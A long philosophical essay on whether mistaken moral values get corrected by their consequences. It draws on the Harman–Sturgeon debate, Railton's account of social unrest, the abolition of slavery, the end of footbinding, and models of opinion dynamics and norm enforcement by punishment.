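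People's judgments do not always pass this test. The MIT handout describes someone who hates children and assumes that any child having fun is up to no good. He would have condemned the children whatever they were doing, so the wrongness of burning the cat does not help explain why he condemned it. The owners have the opposite failing. They think the arrangement is permissible, and they would think the same if the hill people worked for fair wages and could leave when they liked, so their verdict does not depend on whether the arrangement is wrong. Even if Sturgeon is right that moral facts often explain moral judgments, they do not explain the judgments of people with this sort of error, who most need correction.

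Sturgeon acknowledged that Harman may instead have been asking whether you would still have thought the act wrong if it had been exactly the same except that it was not wrong. Presumably you would. But Sturgeon pointed out that the physicist fares no better under the same test. If his theory were badly mistaken and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, he would still have seen the trail and thought "There goes a proton." On this reading, moral and physical facts both fail the test, so Harman has not found a special problem for ethics.

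*Against Explanationist Skepticism* (Pust 2001) finds this unsatisfactory. Your judgment was about what these children were doing, so it seems odd to test it by imagining them doing something else. But if we hold the act fixed and suppose that it was not wrong, we suppose something impossible, given supervenience, and the test gives no useful result in such cases. The problem is clearer with the man in Room 306, because the description fixes everything about the case. If we change the case until killing him is acceptable, we are no longer asking about the judgment we made.

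Passing the test may also not be enough. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of Charles, who believes that Alice is good because she kept her word when it was hard to. Her keeping her word completely explains his belief, so her goodness adds nothing to the explanation. Philosophers call a property like this epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the real causes but causes nothing itself. A defender of Harman can therefore accept that Charles would have thought less of Alice if she had been less good, and still deny that her goodness explains his opinion.

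Applied strictly, this reasoning would rule out much more than ethics. Field (2010), in a thesis on Sturgeon's realism, notes that biological properties depend on chemical ones, and chemical properties on microphysical ones, in much the same way as Sturgeon thinks moral properties depend on natural ones. Similarly, very different physical states might realise pain in different creatures, yet we usually still accept that pain can explain why someone groans.

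Harman's answer, in effect, is that we should accept such properties only if they are useful in explanations. Colours are useful in this way. Physics can describe the light and the surface, but it is far simpler to say that a thing looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. Harman can find no similar use for moral facts, since it always seems more accurate to explain people's moral observations by their moral views. Sturgeon's best counterexample is perhaps Midshipman Woodworth, who was supposed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, a group of travellers trapped in the Sierra Nevada. Sturgeon explains Woodworth's conduct by saying that he was no damned good. According to Pomona College's notes, this means he was vain, indecisive, unwilling to follow through on his commitments and indifferent to the people he was meant to save. The short version is convenient, but the two sides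 disagree about whether it explains anything that the list does not.

### Injustice as a source of trouble

Harman allowed one way in which we could still have evidence for moral facts. Facts about the average American citizen never explain anything we observe about a particular American, but we can still have evidence for them because they are made up of facts about actual Americans. Moral facts might similarly be made up of facts about people's interests, although Harman thought nobody could yet say exactly how. Railton (1986) made a serious attempt to say how in *Moral Realism*, and his account comes closer than any other in this debate to a reality test for moral beliefs.

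Railton holds that an arrangement is morally right to the extent that people would rationally approve of it if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. He calls this social rationality. The interests that count are people's real ones, which may differ from what they currently want. A man who takes a new job may learn from it that he was wrong about what would suit him, and Railton thinks societies can learn in a roughly similar way.

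1. A society arranges things so that the interests of some group count for little.
2. This creates a potential for dissatisfaction in the group, even if everyone in the society, including its own members, believes that the society is just.
3. Circumstances change. Repression weakens, say, or the group gains resources, or its members have experiences that bring their wants closer to their interests, or they stop believing that change is impossible.
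4. The dissatisfaction comes out, at first perhaps as low morale or a loss of respect for authority, and later as open unrest.
5. The group and its allies press for its interests to carry more weight, and the society's norms shift in that direction.

The second step matters most for the argument with Harman. If people rebelled only because they had come to believe that their treatment was unjust, the belief would explain the rebellion and the injustice would add nothing to the explanation, as with the perverse children. Railton replies that unrest can begin before anyone holds the belief, and can help explain why people come to hold it. He adds that much unrest has conservative aims. Long-suffering groups often act only when somebody takes away a customary right, and they ask for it back, but the result may still be a society that takes more account of them.

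Railton does not claim this mechanism is dependable. Its third step may never happen, because the group is too scattered or frightened to organise, or because its upbringing has taught it to want only what it already has. Children and future generations cannot organise and need other people to take up their interests. Other social forces work against the mechanism. Railton points out that plantation slavery in the New World, one of the most brutal arrangements in history, appeared late and lasted for hundreds of years, and he dismisses as quaint the idea that "the truth will out". He expects norms to come closest to social rationality where nearly everyone can hurt nearly everyone else, as with theft, violence and broken promises, and to fall furthest short where power is very unequal, as with slavery, caste and the treatment of women.

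Neil Sinclair (2006), in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics*, argues that wrongness does not explain anything even when the mechanism works. On Railton's definition, the claim that an imaginary country, Arcadia, is unstable because its institutions are wrong could mean two things. It could mean that Arcadia is unstable because ideally informed and impartial people would disapprove of its institutions. But such people hardly ever exist, and when they don't, their disapproval cannot cause instability. Or it could mean that Arcadia is unstable because its institutions have whatever feature these people would disapprove of, which is presumably that they discount somebody's interests.

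Sinclair then considers two meanings of "discounting" interests. Leaving interests unsatisfied may well cause unrest, but it is not always wrong, since no society can satisfy everybody. Failing to count interests equally is plausibly wrong but need not cause unrest. Sinclair imagines a rich country whose lawmakers think only of high earners, but whose laws happen to leave everyone well provided for, so nobody has much reason to riot. Combining the two meanings doesn't help, because the unsatisfied interests are still what makes people angry. Wrongness may often be present when there is unrest, but that doesn't mean it explains the unrest, just as an object's colour doesn't explain its weight even though every coloured object has a mass.

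The blog post *Normative Explanations* (2007) raises a different problem. Railton's standard resembles utilitarianism because it adds up everyone's interests. But people who lose out tend to resent it even when their loss increases the total, so a society seeking peace would probably move towards more equal shares rather than the greatest total. One could also object that groups win concessions through their ability to make trouble, which need not match how badly they have been wronged.

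Sinclair's objection seems good, at least against the claim that wrongness itself belongs in a scientific account of unrest. But it matters less for correcting moral error. A smoke alarm warns people of danger even though it only reacts to particles in the air. Similarly, if unjust arrangements usually leave some people's interests badly unmet, and this usually makes trouble for those in charge, then a society with unjust values will often receive a warning, even if the injustice itself doesn't cause the trouble.

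Social unrest is an unreliable sign of injustice. Victims may not revolt if they cannot organise or have learned to be content. Unrest can also occur when nothing is wrong, since privileged people may riot when they lose their privileges, and slave owners would be very angry if somebody freed their slaves. People can also misinterpret unrest. An owner who loses money because of a revolt has learned that slavery is expensive, but he may conclude that he needs more guards, or decide, as Cartwright did, that the runaways are ill. To conclude that slavery is wrong, he needs further thought, which the revolt may prompt but does not supply. The philosopher Joshua Cohen has argued that slavery's injustice contributed to its end, but that is a historical claim and needs historical evidence.

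### Evidence that nobody has to look at

Most of this dispute concerns whether moral claims can have evidence for or against them. A society's chance of escaping a moral error depends at least as much on whether anything will make its members notice it. Philosophers often discuss these two questions together, but the answers need not match.

People can have evidence against a belief without facing any practical pressure to give it up. A civilisation could believe indefinitely that there is a largest prime number, because the mistake wouldn't make its harvests fail. Yet the proof that there is no such number takes only a few lines, and anyone who follows it has excellent evidence. People can also change their position under pressure without getting any evidence, as the Soviet geneticists did when they recanted in 1948.

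There is a good case that moral claims can have evidence even if Harman is right about the cat. Pust reconstructs Harman's argument as resting on the principle that, apart from beliefs about what judgments we make, we may believe only what helps explain why we make them. Pust replies that this principle fails its own test, because its truth does not seem to help explain any of our judgments. Its defenders cannot consistently support it with intuitions about which beliefs are justified, because the principle implies that such intuitions are not evidence about justification. It would also rule out many beliefs outside ethics, including beliefs about what counts as knowledge. If we reject it, we can count our reaction to the man in Room 306 as evidence against always saving the greater number, without having to show that the wrongness of killing him caused the reaction.

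Robert Sinclair reaches a compatible conclusion by a different argument. He thinks Quine and White both overstated the importance of observation. People who disagree about one moral claim can usually find others they agree on and argue from those. A moral view can also gain or lose support depending on how well it fits with their other beliefs.

A slave owner has plenty of this kind of evidence. He could ask himself whether he would accept the arrangement if he had been born in the hills. He might recall that he thought it monstrous when pirates enslaved his cousin. He needs no laboratory or free press to do this, but he can also avoid doing it, and he has some reason to. The salt farmer, by contrast, sees his barley die whether or not he stops to reflect.

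If the owner does try, he will be testing his principle against his feelings about particular cases. Both probably come from the same upbringing, so they may agree and both be wrong. A physicist's hunches can share an error with his theory too, but what he sees in a cloud chamber may still contradict both.

Luckily, upbringings are seldom that consistent. People who have learned to love their own children and to hate being robbed already hold beliefs that fit badly with slavery, and an argument against slavery can appeal to those beliefs. Someone still has to make the argument, and the owner has to keep listening. Even then, he can resolve the inconsistency by revising the wrong belief, since, as White points out, we may revise any of several. He can keep the principle that it is wrong to enslave people and decide that the hill people are not quite people. Railton mentions that tribal peoples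 have often had a single word for their own tribe and for humanity.

We can therefore claim that false moral beliefs often escape reality tests without doubting moral truth or moral knowledge. Someone who thinks the evidence against slavery is overwhelming can accept this claim as readily as a sceptic can. It requires only that moral evidence seldom reaches people who aren't looking for it. The best reason to doubt this is Railton's mechanism, since rebels confront even people who aren't looking for moral evidence. It is less clear how often those people have changed their minds about what is right rather than merely given in.

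## Have mistaken values been overturned by their consequences?

In 1770 slavery was legal in every European colony in the Americas, and today it is legal nowhere. If bad consequences ever overturn a moral belief, slavery should be an example, because its consequences were terrible and almost nobody now defends it. But slavery had always been terrible for slaves. For its consequences to have ended it, they must also have harmed the people with the power to end it, or at least caught their attention, and that must have been why those people acted.

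### Resistance and its limits

In *The Arc of the Moral Universe*, the political philosopher Joshua Cohen (1997) argues that slavery ended partly because it was unjust. Slaves cared about their material well-being, autonomy and dignity as much as anyone else. Slavery was unjust because it overrode these interests, and this also gave slaves a constant reason to resist. They worked slowly, broke tools, ran away and occasionally rebelled, and their owners had to pay for overseers and patrols. Other people saw the injustice and opposed slavery on moral grounds. Both kinds of opposition made slavery harder to sustain than a system its workers could accept.

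This is close to Railton's account of unrest, with the consciences of outsiders added. It invites the same objection, that the slaves' unmet interests explain everything and the injustice adds nothing to the explanation. Leiter (2009) argues in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations* that nobody has shown that moral facts belong in the best explanation of anything. But if resistance brought slavery down, bad consequences ended a bad practice, whether or not moral facts are part of the explanation.

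Resistance did end slavery in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, where slaves rose in 1791. Two years later French officials, who needed soldiers against Spain and Britain, declared them free, and in 1794 the government in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies. In 1802 Napoleon restored it in Guadeloupe. Haiti stayed free because its people defeated the army he sent there. France had abolished slavery under pressure and restored it once the pressure was gone, so its rulers had evidently not learned that slavery was wrong.

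In Jamaica, tens of thousands of slaves stopped work and rose at Christmas 1831. The authorities crushed the revolt and executed more than 300 people, but many historians think it hastened Parliament's vote for emancipation in 1833. Such revolts were rare. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that a slave could lose an arm or an ear for disobedience. He finds it extraordinary that there were any revolts. He also knows of no case in the Americas in which slaveholders gave up slavery because it had stopped paying. Resistance cost the owners money, but they could afford it for more than three centuries.

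Michael Blake (2012), in a review of Cohen's *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, doubts that an institution's injustice helps us much in predicting how long it will survive, because people are good at convincing themselves that justice, properly understood, is on their side. He also asks what it takes for an institution to disappear. After federal troops left the American South, white governments brought back many of slavery's worst features under other names, so much of the belief behind slavery can survive in a society that no longer uses the word.

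### What abolition cost Britain

Slavery may have failed because it became unprofitable. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery when its economy no longer needed it. If so, a kind of reality test did end slavery, but it tested whether slavery was profitable rather than whether it was right.

Most specialists no longer accept the simplest version of this argument. Boston Review's *Slave Trade on Trial* says the best evidence is against a "natural death" of the slave trade under industrial capitalism. When Parliament abolished the British trade in 1807, British ships were carrying about half of all slaves taken across the Atlantic, British colonies were growing more than half of the world's sugar, and both shares were rising.

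Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade, including emancipation, cost about 1.8% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. For comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23% of national product between 1975 and 1996. About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly of disease on the West African station.

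The largest costs were the lost slave trade (0.55% of national income a year) and lost exports to the British West Indies (0.54%). Naval, legal and diplomatic costs came to only 0.05%, and compensation to slaveholders to 0.09%. The two trade figures are estimates of the business Britain would have done if it had carried on, so they are less certain than a naval budget. But it is hard to dispute that Britain lost business. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled.

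Britons could hardly have missed this, because opponents of abolition publicised the costs energetically and the abolitionists' predictions kept proving too optimistic. Abolitionists had expected other countries to follow Britain's example, and free labour to grow sugar as cheaply as slaves did, but neither happened. Some supporters had never expected to gain. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade while saying that they expected its abolition to reduce their exports. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan on parliamentary votes to end the naval patrols, which finds that ideology was the dominant factor in support for the patrols.

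If Britain had revised its values according to their material results, it would probably have resumed slave trading by about 1840. It did retreat a little in 1846, when Parliament equalised the sugar duties and let slave-grown sugar compete on the same terms as sugar from free colonies. But in 1850 Parliament voted to keep the naval squadron that patrolled the African coast for slave ships.

Many abolitionists did think about consequences, though of another kind. According to Kaufmann and Pape, the core of the movement came from Protestant sects outside the established Church, whose members believed that God would punish England for slavery and other national sins. This factual prediction happened to support the right side, but it was no more testable than Lysenko's denial of genes was on a farm.

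### A movement that might never have started

Kaufmann and Pape say that by the 1780s most Britons had long thought slavery immoral, and that attempts to defend it on principle died out after a court ruled in 1772 in favour of James Somerset, a slave whose owner wanted to ship him out of England. The slave trade flourished anyway. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Brown says that people are often shocked by something and then do nothing about it. He compares slavery to eating meat, which he considers unethical, though he told 80,000 Hours that he eats a lot of meat.

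Seeing the harm up close didn't do much to correct mistaken values. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes John Newton, a devout Christian who traded in slaves. Newton could see what happened to his captives as well as anyone, and he had no scruples about it. He came to look back on the trade with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it.

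Brown therefore thinks the hard thing to explain is why a movement began at all, and he attributes it largely to an accident of politics. In the 1770s, as Britain and its American colonies quarrelled over taxes and self-government, British writers mocked the colonists for demanding liberty while owning slaves. The colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side meant to free anyone, but both were now treating slavery as somebody's fault, when people had mostly treated it as the way of the world. If slavery was shameful, opposing it was a way to show virtue.

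After Britain lost the war, Brown says, members of its elite spent a few years wondering what had gone wrong with the empire, and a minority thought the answer might include slavery. Slavery had not caused Britain to lose the colonies, so if this was learning from experience, it was the superstitious kind that Levitt and March describe. These doubts gave an opportunity to people such as Thomas Clarkson, an ambitious man in his twenties who was the first to think of a national public campaign against the slave trade.

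Brown thinks some attack on slavery became far more likely once there was an organised movement that could wait for a friendly government. Such governments came to power in 1806 and again after the electoral reform of 1832, for reasons unrelated to slavery. He thinks that without the movement, slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

Brown accepts that nobody can prove such a claim. He also says that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force, which seems too strong given what happened in Haiti. An accidental start is compatible with Cohen's argument, because a movement needs a case to make as well as a trigger, and the suffering and resistance of slaves gave abolitionists most of what they had to say. But if Brown is even roughly right, the evidence against slavery had been available for centuries before a dispute about something else made people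 act on it.

### Emancipation as an experiment

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives consequences a larger role. As a pragmatist, she holds that people can improve their moral principles through "experiments in living", in which they try out a principle in social practice and judge it by how the people affected fare and respond. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she treats every society that ended slavery, including Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, as such an experiment.

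Planters, officials and freed people disagreed about what emancipation was testing. Many white observers wanted to know whether black people would work without the whip. Even abolitionists had doubted it. The French philosopher Condorcet believed in universal rights but wanted gradual emancipation, because he imagined that people freed all at once would form mobs and wreck the colonies. Britain's Parliament made field workers "apprentices". According to EuropeNow's *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery*, they were to work unpaid for forty and a half hours a week until 1840. Parliament abandoned the scheme two years early.

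When freed people could choose, many left the sugar estates to grow food on their own plots, or refused to work such long hours. Planters judged emancipation by sugar output and concluded that it was failing. In Tam's summary in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Anderson replies that slavery had left people poor and exhausted, so it was reasonable for them to feed themselves first, recover from their injuries and spend time with their families. White observers admired a man who was his own master, but called black farmers lazy for becoming their own masters.

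The same drop in sugar exports was thus a failure by the planters' standard and a success by the freed people's, and the results could not settle which standard to use. This is why Anderson thinks the freed people's part in the experiment was essential. By refusing terms that resembled slavery and bargaining for better ones, they changed what others understood freedom to mean and gained more of it than many white abolitionists had planned to give them.

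If we call a change progress because it brought people closer to our own values, we are merely congratulating ourselves. To avoid this old difficulty, Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging the process that produced the change. A change is more likely to be an improvement if it came about through a reduction in bias or an experiment in living. This approach avoids assuming that our own values are right, though perhaps not completely. Emancipation affected slaveholders too, and most of them thought it had gone badly. Anderson can discount their verdict by arguing that unaccountable power distorts people's judgment, a psychological claim with considerable historical support. But someone who thought slaveholders had a right to their slaves would still want the slaveholders' losses counted.

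Tam objects that Anderson's account does not fit Britain, where slaves had no equal or direct part in the campaign. White Britons founded the societies, signed the petitions and gave up sugar. Tam thinks abolitionists succeeded by persuading their compatriots that the slave trade disgraced the nation. Brown adds that hardly any abolitionist asked slaves what they wanted. These points seem right about how the campaign began, and they may help explain why emancipation came with apprenticeship. Anderson's account is stronger on what came afterwards, when freed people could speak and act for themselves.

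The experiments also came late. They could show that free societies were possible only to people in places that still had slavery, and those people disagreed about the results. In the United States, abolitionists cited the peaceful emancipation in the West Indies, while defenders of slavery cited the fall in sugar production there.

### The facts that slavery leaned on

Condorcet's fears were about matters of fact, and so was much of the case for slavery. Its defenders said that black people could not look after themselves, that they were happier as slaves and that the colonies would be ruined without slavery. In the 1850s the Virginian writer George Fitzhugh argued that Southern slaves lived better than free workers. Anyone who thought slavery permissible for such reasons had a mixed belief, and reality could test the factual part.

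The philosopher Allen Buchanan, who grew up in the segregated American South, thinks that much moral error works like this. In *Social Moral Epistemology* (2002) he argues that a racist society needs only to teach children falsehoods about other people, through parents, teachers and ministers they have every reason to trust. The children can still have sympathy and a sense of fairness. A kind child who believes that some people are dangerous or barely feel pain will treat them badly with a clear conscience. Buchanan therefore wants moral philosophers to study how institutions spread true and false beliefs of this sort, and to compare how well different institutions spread the true ones.

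If he is right, moral errors are more exposed to evidence than they seem. Some of the factual claims used to defend slavery did lose credibility. Anderson notes that when slaves freed themselves and served as soldiers, it became harder to maintain that they were unfit for freedom. Other claims persisted despite contrary evidence. The United States census of 1840 seemed to show that insanity was about ten times as common among black people in the free states as in the slave states. Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts physician, checked the returns and found towns that had recorded insane black residents but no black residents at all. In Worcester, the 133 black people listed as insane were white patients at the state hospital. The American Statistical Association asked Congress for a correction in 1844. John C. Calhoun, then secretary of state, defended the figures and cited them to the British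 government as proof that freedom harmed black people.

As with Lysenko, the false claim survived because powerful people wanted it. Even if Calhoun had accepted the correction, he might have found another reason for slavery, as the owners of the hill people might. Anderson's work on power suggests that slaveholders often believed such statistics because they owned slaves. Buchanan's trusting child has no such motive, so a correction may be more likely to change the child's mind.

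Some of the factual claims used to defend slavery were also true. Slaveholders predicted that free workers would not keep up the output of the sugar estates, and Brown says they were largely right. Kaufmann and Pape agree that free labour was less efficient at growing sugar. Abolitionists who had promised otherwise were wrong about output but still had the better case, because the wrongness of slavery never depended on its productivity. A society that judged slavery by its productivity might have drawn the wrong moral conclusion from accurate evidence.

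It is hard to quantify how much moral error depends on false facts. The British case suggests that removing the beliefs that support a moral error isn't enough to end it, since the principled defence of slavery had largely collapsed by the 1770s, yet the trade grew for another thirty years.

### How footbinding ended

For most of a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their young daughters' feet, bending the toes under and breaking the arch to keep the feet very small. It was agonising and often crippled the girl for life. The women who did the binding had usually gone through it themselves, so ignorance of the consequences cannot explain why it lasted. A Manchu emperor banned footbinding in the 1660s, but the practice continued and he withdrew the ban within a few years.

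The political scientist Gerry Mackie offers an explanation in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996). Where families wanted brides with bound feet, parents who spared their daughter risked leaving her unmarried. A family could see that the practice was cruel and still correctly judge that stopping alone was too risky. But if enough families stopped together, their children could marry one another and the risk would disappear.

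From the 1870s, missionaries and later Chinese campaigners arranged this by founding societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second pledge meant that daughters with unbound feet would have men to marry. The campaigners also publicised the harm and told people that the rest of the world did not bind feet. In Dingxian, a conservative rural county south of Beijing, Mackie reports that the proportion of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and almost zero in 1919.

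There are other explanations for the end of footbinding. In *The Honor Code*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah credits a change in ideas of honour, as he does for the end of the British slave trade. This fits with Mackie's account, since people who feel that a custom shames their country have a reason to sign a pledge against it. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates disagree more sharply. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), they argue from interviews with elderly village women that footbinding kept girls sitting at useful handwork, such as spinning, and that it declined when factory-made yarn and cloth made this work worthless. In some villages it lasted decades longer than in Dingxian, which we would not expect if pledges alone had ended it.

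Bossen and Gates argue that footbinding ended partly because its effect on the family's earnings changed. Mackie argues that its consequences had been plain for centuries, and that people needed a way to act on them together. Neither account attributes the end of footbinding to parents discovering that it hurt girls.

### Competition between societies

Perhaps the test works at a larger scale. Even if no society learns that its norms are bad, societies with bad norms might do worse than their neighbours and disappear.

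Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson tried to measure how fast this could happen in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995). They used anthropologists' accounts of five regions of New Guinea, where small societies had competed without a state to keep the peace, to work out how often local groups ceased to exist. The survivors of a defeated group usually scattered and joined other groups, and their old group's customs were lost. Depending on the region, about 2% to 31% of groups disappeared in each 25-year generation.

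At such rates, a helpful norm would take centuries to spread. Suppose that a tenth of all groups have the norm and never collapse, while a fifth of the other groups collapse in each generation and the surviving groups of both kinds split to replace them. The norm would then take about 20 generations, or 500 years, to reach nine tenths of the groups. If only a tenth of the other groups collapsed in each generation, it would take about 1,000 years. Soltis and his colleagues reached much the same figures and regarded them as a minimum, because in reality groups fall for many reasons unrelated to any one norm. They concluded that this kind of selection is too slow to explain changes that take less than 500 to 1,000 years.

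Norms can spread faster when people copy successful neighbours, or when one state is strong enough to impose its own. But in all these cases the norms that spread are those that help a society survive, grow or win, so a horrible norm, such as enslaving defeated enemies, could spread widely.

Abolition would have looked like a losing norm for several decades. Britain's share of the world's sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850, and slave-owning rivals took over the markets it had left. The norm spread anyway because Britain was rich enough to bear the loss and had a navy that could coerce Brazil and other slave-importing countries. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with about 80% of the reduction in the Atlantic trade. If the strongest naval power of the age had been committed to slavery, it could have used the same ships to protect the practice.

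Sauer (2023) is more hopeful. In *Moral Teleology*, he argues that social change is biased towards moral improvement because the processes by which each generation takes over its norms from the last tend to favour better ones. As societies grow, for example, they have reason to admit more people to the benefits of cooperation on fairer terms. Sauer claims a tendency, not a guarantee, and he may be right. But footbinding lasted for centuries and slavery for millennia, so such a tendency could easily leave a bad value in place for centuries. Competition between societies also cannot replace a bad value that every society holds, because no society has a better alternative.

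### Victims who cannot protest

Slaves could run away, break tools, fight and, once free, tell others what they had been through. Animals can do much less. A pig can squeal and a hen can peck, but they cannot organise, and farmers can often remove whatever inconvenience they cause. For example, many egg producers trim their hens' beaks so that the birds do less damage when they peck one another in crowded barns, without making the barns any less crowded.

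Animals therefore depend on people to speak for them, as the advocacy group Animal Charity Evaluators points out in comparing its cause with British abolitionism. The comparison is partly encouraging, because if Tam is right that slaves had little direct part in the British campaign, outsiders can win a great deal for people who are far away and cannot vote. They have won something for animals too. Britain passed its first law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, eleven years before it voted to free its slaves.

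But those who speak for others can misjudge what the others need, and such mistakes are harder to correct for hens than they were for freed people in Jamaica, who could refuse the terms that their well-wishers had arranged for them. Hens cannot tell reformers that they have designed the wrong kind of barn. Scientists can find out a little by experiment, for instance by measuring how heavy a door a hen will push open to reach a nest. Like a laboratory test of fertiliser, this repairs one of the broken links, because it detects something that farmers would otherwise not see. People can still decide that what a hen wants doesn't matter.

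People living in the year 2300 may suffer a great deal because of what we believe and do now, but we will be dead before they can complain, so their suffering cannot make us reconsider. We can only predict it and choose whether to care. They may never complain at all, because if they have inherited the values that led us to harm them, they may see nothing wrong with what we did.

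## What keeps a shared belief in place when nothing tests it?

A value that complaints can't correct may last for a very long time, but it may also disappear within a century, because a belief that nothing corrects may have nothing keeping it stable either. Lock-in requires more than the absence of a test. A few simple models help to show what keeps a belief in place.

### A pull towards the truth

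Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, modelled a group in which some people seek the truth and the others only exchange opinions. Each person's opinion is a number between 0 and 1, and so is the truth. In every round, each person averages all the opinions fairly close to their own. Truth seekers then move a share *a* of the way from that average towards the truth. The share represents their contact with reality, such as seeing a field of dead barley.

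The simplest case is a uniform population, in which everyone starts with the same opinion *x* and feels the same pull towards the truth *T*. The opinion in the next round is then

*x*′ = *aT* + (1 − *a*)*x*

and the error shrinks by the factor (1 − *a*) each time. If *a* is 0.05, the error halves in about 14 rounds. If *a* is 0.005, halving it takes about 138 rounds, and if *a* is 0 it never shrinks at all. These figures are only illustrations, since a round could be a season or a generation and nobody has measured *a* for a real society.

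In the long run, then, a very poor test is much more like a good test than like no test. Hegselmann and Krause prove a general version of this, the Funnel theorem. Under fairly weak conditions on how people exchange opinions, everyone reaches the truth if everyone has any inclination to seek it, however small. If Railton is right that injustice tends to make trouble for those in charge, moral beliefs may have a small positive *a*, and the theorem would seem to imply that moral errors will eventually disappear.

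But in the model, experience only ever pulls people towards the truth. Bloodletting calmed feverish patients, so experience pulled doctors towards a false belief, and more experience wouldn't have corrected it. Social unrest may also pull in the wrong direction, since it favours whoever can make the most trouble. If a moral belief had a small *a* that pulled the wrong way, it would reliably settle in the wrong place.

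A second theorem, called Leading the Pack, shows that under certain conditions a single truth seeker can lead everyone else to the truth, though it may take a long time. In a group of 100 people who all listen to one another, one seeker with an *a* of 0.05 moves the average only 0.0005 of the way to the truth per round, so halving the error takes nearly 1,400 rounds.

The seeker also has to keep the others' attention. Suppose two people hold the opinion 0.3, the truth is 0.8, and each ignores anyone whose opinion is more than 0.2 away. If one of them is a seeker whose attraction to the truth, *a*, is 0.5, she jumps to 0.55 in one round, and her friend stops listening and stays at 0.3 permanently. If her *a* is only 0.1, she moves to 0.35, he follows, and both eventually reach 0.8. Su and Yu (2017), in *Free Information Flow Benefits Truth Seeking*, note that a stronger attraction to the truth,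 or a larger number of seekers, can keep everyone else from reaching it.

### Drift

When *a* is 0, the equation for the uniform population becomes *x*′ = *x*, and opinion stops changing. This apparent lock-in occurs only because the model contains nothing that could disturb people's opinions, as wars, plagues, bestselling novels and charismatic preachers do in real societies.

Suppose some such event pushes everyone's opinion up or down at random in each round, typically by 0.01. An untested opinion's typical distance from its starting point then grows with the square root of the number of rounds, reaching about 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.5, or half the scale, after 2,500. The same shocks also move a tested opinion, but it typically stays within about 0.03 of the truth if *a* is 0.05, and within about 0.1 if *a* is 0.005. A reality test therefore protects true beliefs as well as correcting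 false ones, whereas a society that drifts out of a moral error without any test can drift back into it.

Some values seem to change like this. In Victorian Britain, people expected a respectable widow to wear mourning for two years or more. By the 1930s hardly anyone did, although no discovery had shown that two years was wrong. Many historians partly attribute the change to the First World War, which bereaved so many families at once that the custom was hard to keep up.

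It matters that the war happened to everyone, because shocks that strike people separately mostly cancel out. In a society of 10,000 people who all give one another's opinions equal weight, separate shocks of 0.01 move the average by only about 0.0001 per round, and a drift of 0.1 would take about a million rounds. So a large society whose members talk to one another a lot can hold an untested belief fairly steady until something affects them all at once.

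Random shocks to people's opinions can even help them find the truth, if someone is seeking it. Su and Yu add such shocks to Hegselmann and Krause's model and prove that, with at least one truth seeker and small enough shocks, everyone eventually gets near the truth and stays there. In one of their simulations, half of 20 people are truth seekers, and nobody listens to anyone whose opinion is more than 0.2 from their own. Some of the group never reach the truth without shocks, but shocks of up to 0.02 get everyone close to it by moving stranded people within range of others who are nearer the truth.

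Su and Yu call these shocks "free information flow", but the shocks are random and contain no information. Their proof also gives little indication of how long people must wait, because it relies on a run of shocks that happen to push everyone in the right direction at the same time. The shocks help by moving people closer to truth seekers, so they don't help if there are none. The result therefore offers some hope that people who are wrong about fertiliser will be corrected if they know a chemist, but no such hope when the mistake is about something nobody can check.

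### Punishment, for good rules and bad

An untested value persists if something brings people back whenever they stray from it, and punishment by other people can do this. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) considers people who follow a rule, punish those who break it, and also punish those who fail to punish. If the punishment is severe enough, such people can sustain almost any rule, whether or not it benefits the group.

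Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, work out when obeying pays in a similar model. Let *C* be the cost of obeying, *N* the number of people in the group, *p* the share of them who punish, *e* the chance that a punisher fails to act, and *ρ* the harm that each punisher does to a rule-breaker. Obeying pays when

*Np*(1 − *e*)*ρ* > *C*

The punishment a rule-breaker can expect must be greater than what they would lose by complying. In a village of 100 people, for example, each person might lose 20 points by following a custom. Each punisher takes 1 point from a rule-breaker but overlooks one offence in 20. Following the custom is then in a villager's interest if at least 22 villagers punish those who don't. Even if the other 78 think the custom absurd, it is still in their interest to follow it.

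A rule-breaker enjoys the rule's benefit to the group as much as anyone else, so that benefit gives nobody a reason to obey and doesn't appear in the condition. The condition is therefore the same for a rule about sharing irrigation water and for a custom like footbinding. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, a 2020 review of this research, likewise treats following a norm as self-interested once violations are punished.

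*Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* (2022) concludes from a model that harmful norms are just as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, because a norm's evolution depends on its burden on the individual and not on its benefit to the group. That is probably too pessimistic about real societies. Competition between groups favours useful norms, even if it takes centuries, and people sometimes discuss whether a rule is a good idea before they adopt it.

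The basic point has experimental support, though. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) describes a game in which players could pay into a common pot. In most games of this kind, paying in costs the player something but benefits the group, but here it made everyone worse off, including the person who paid. Players still paid in more when they could punish one another.

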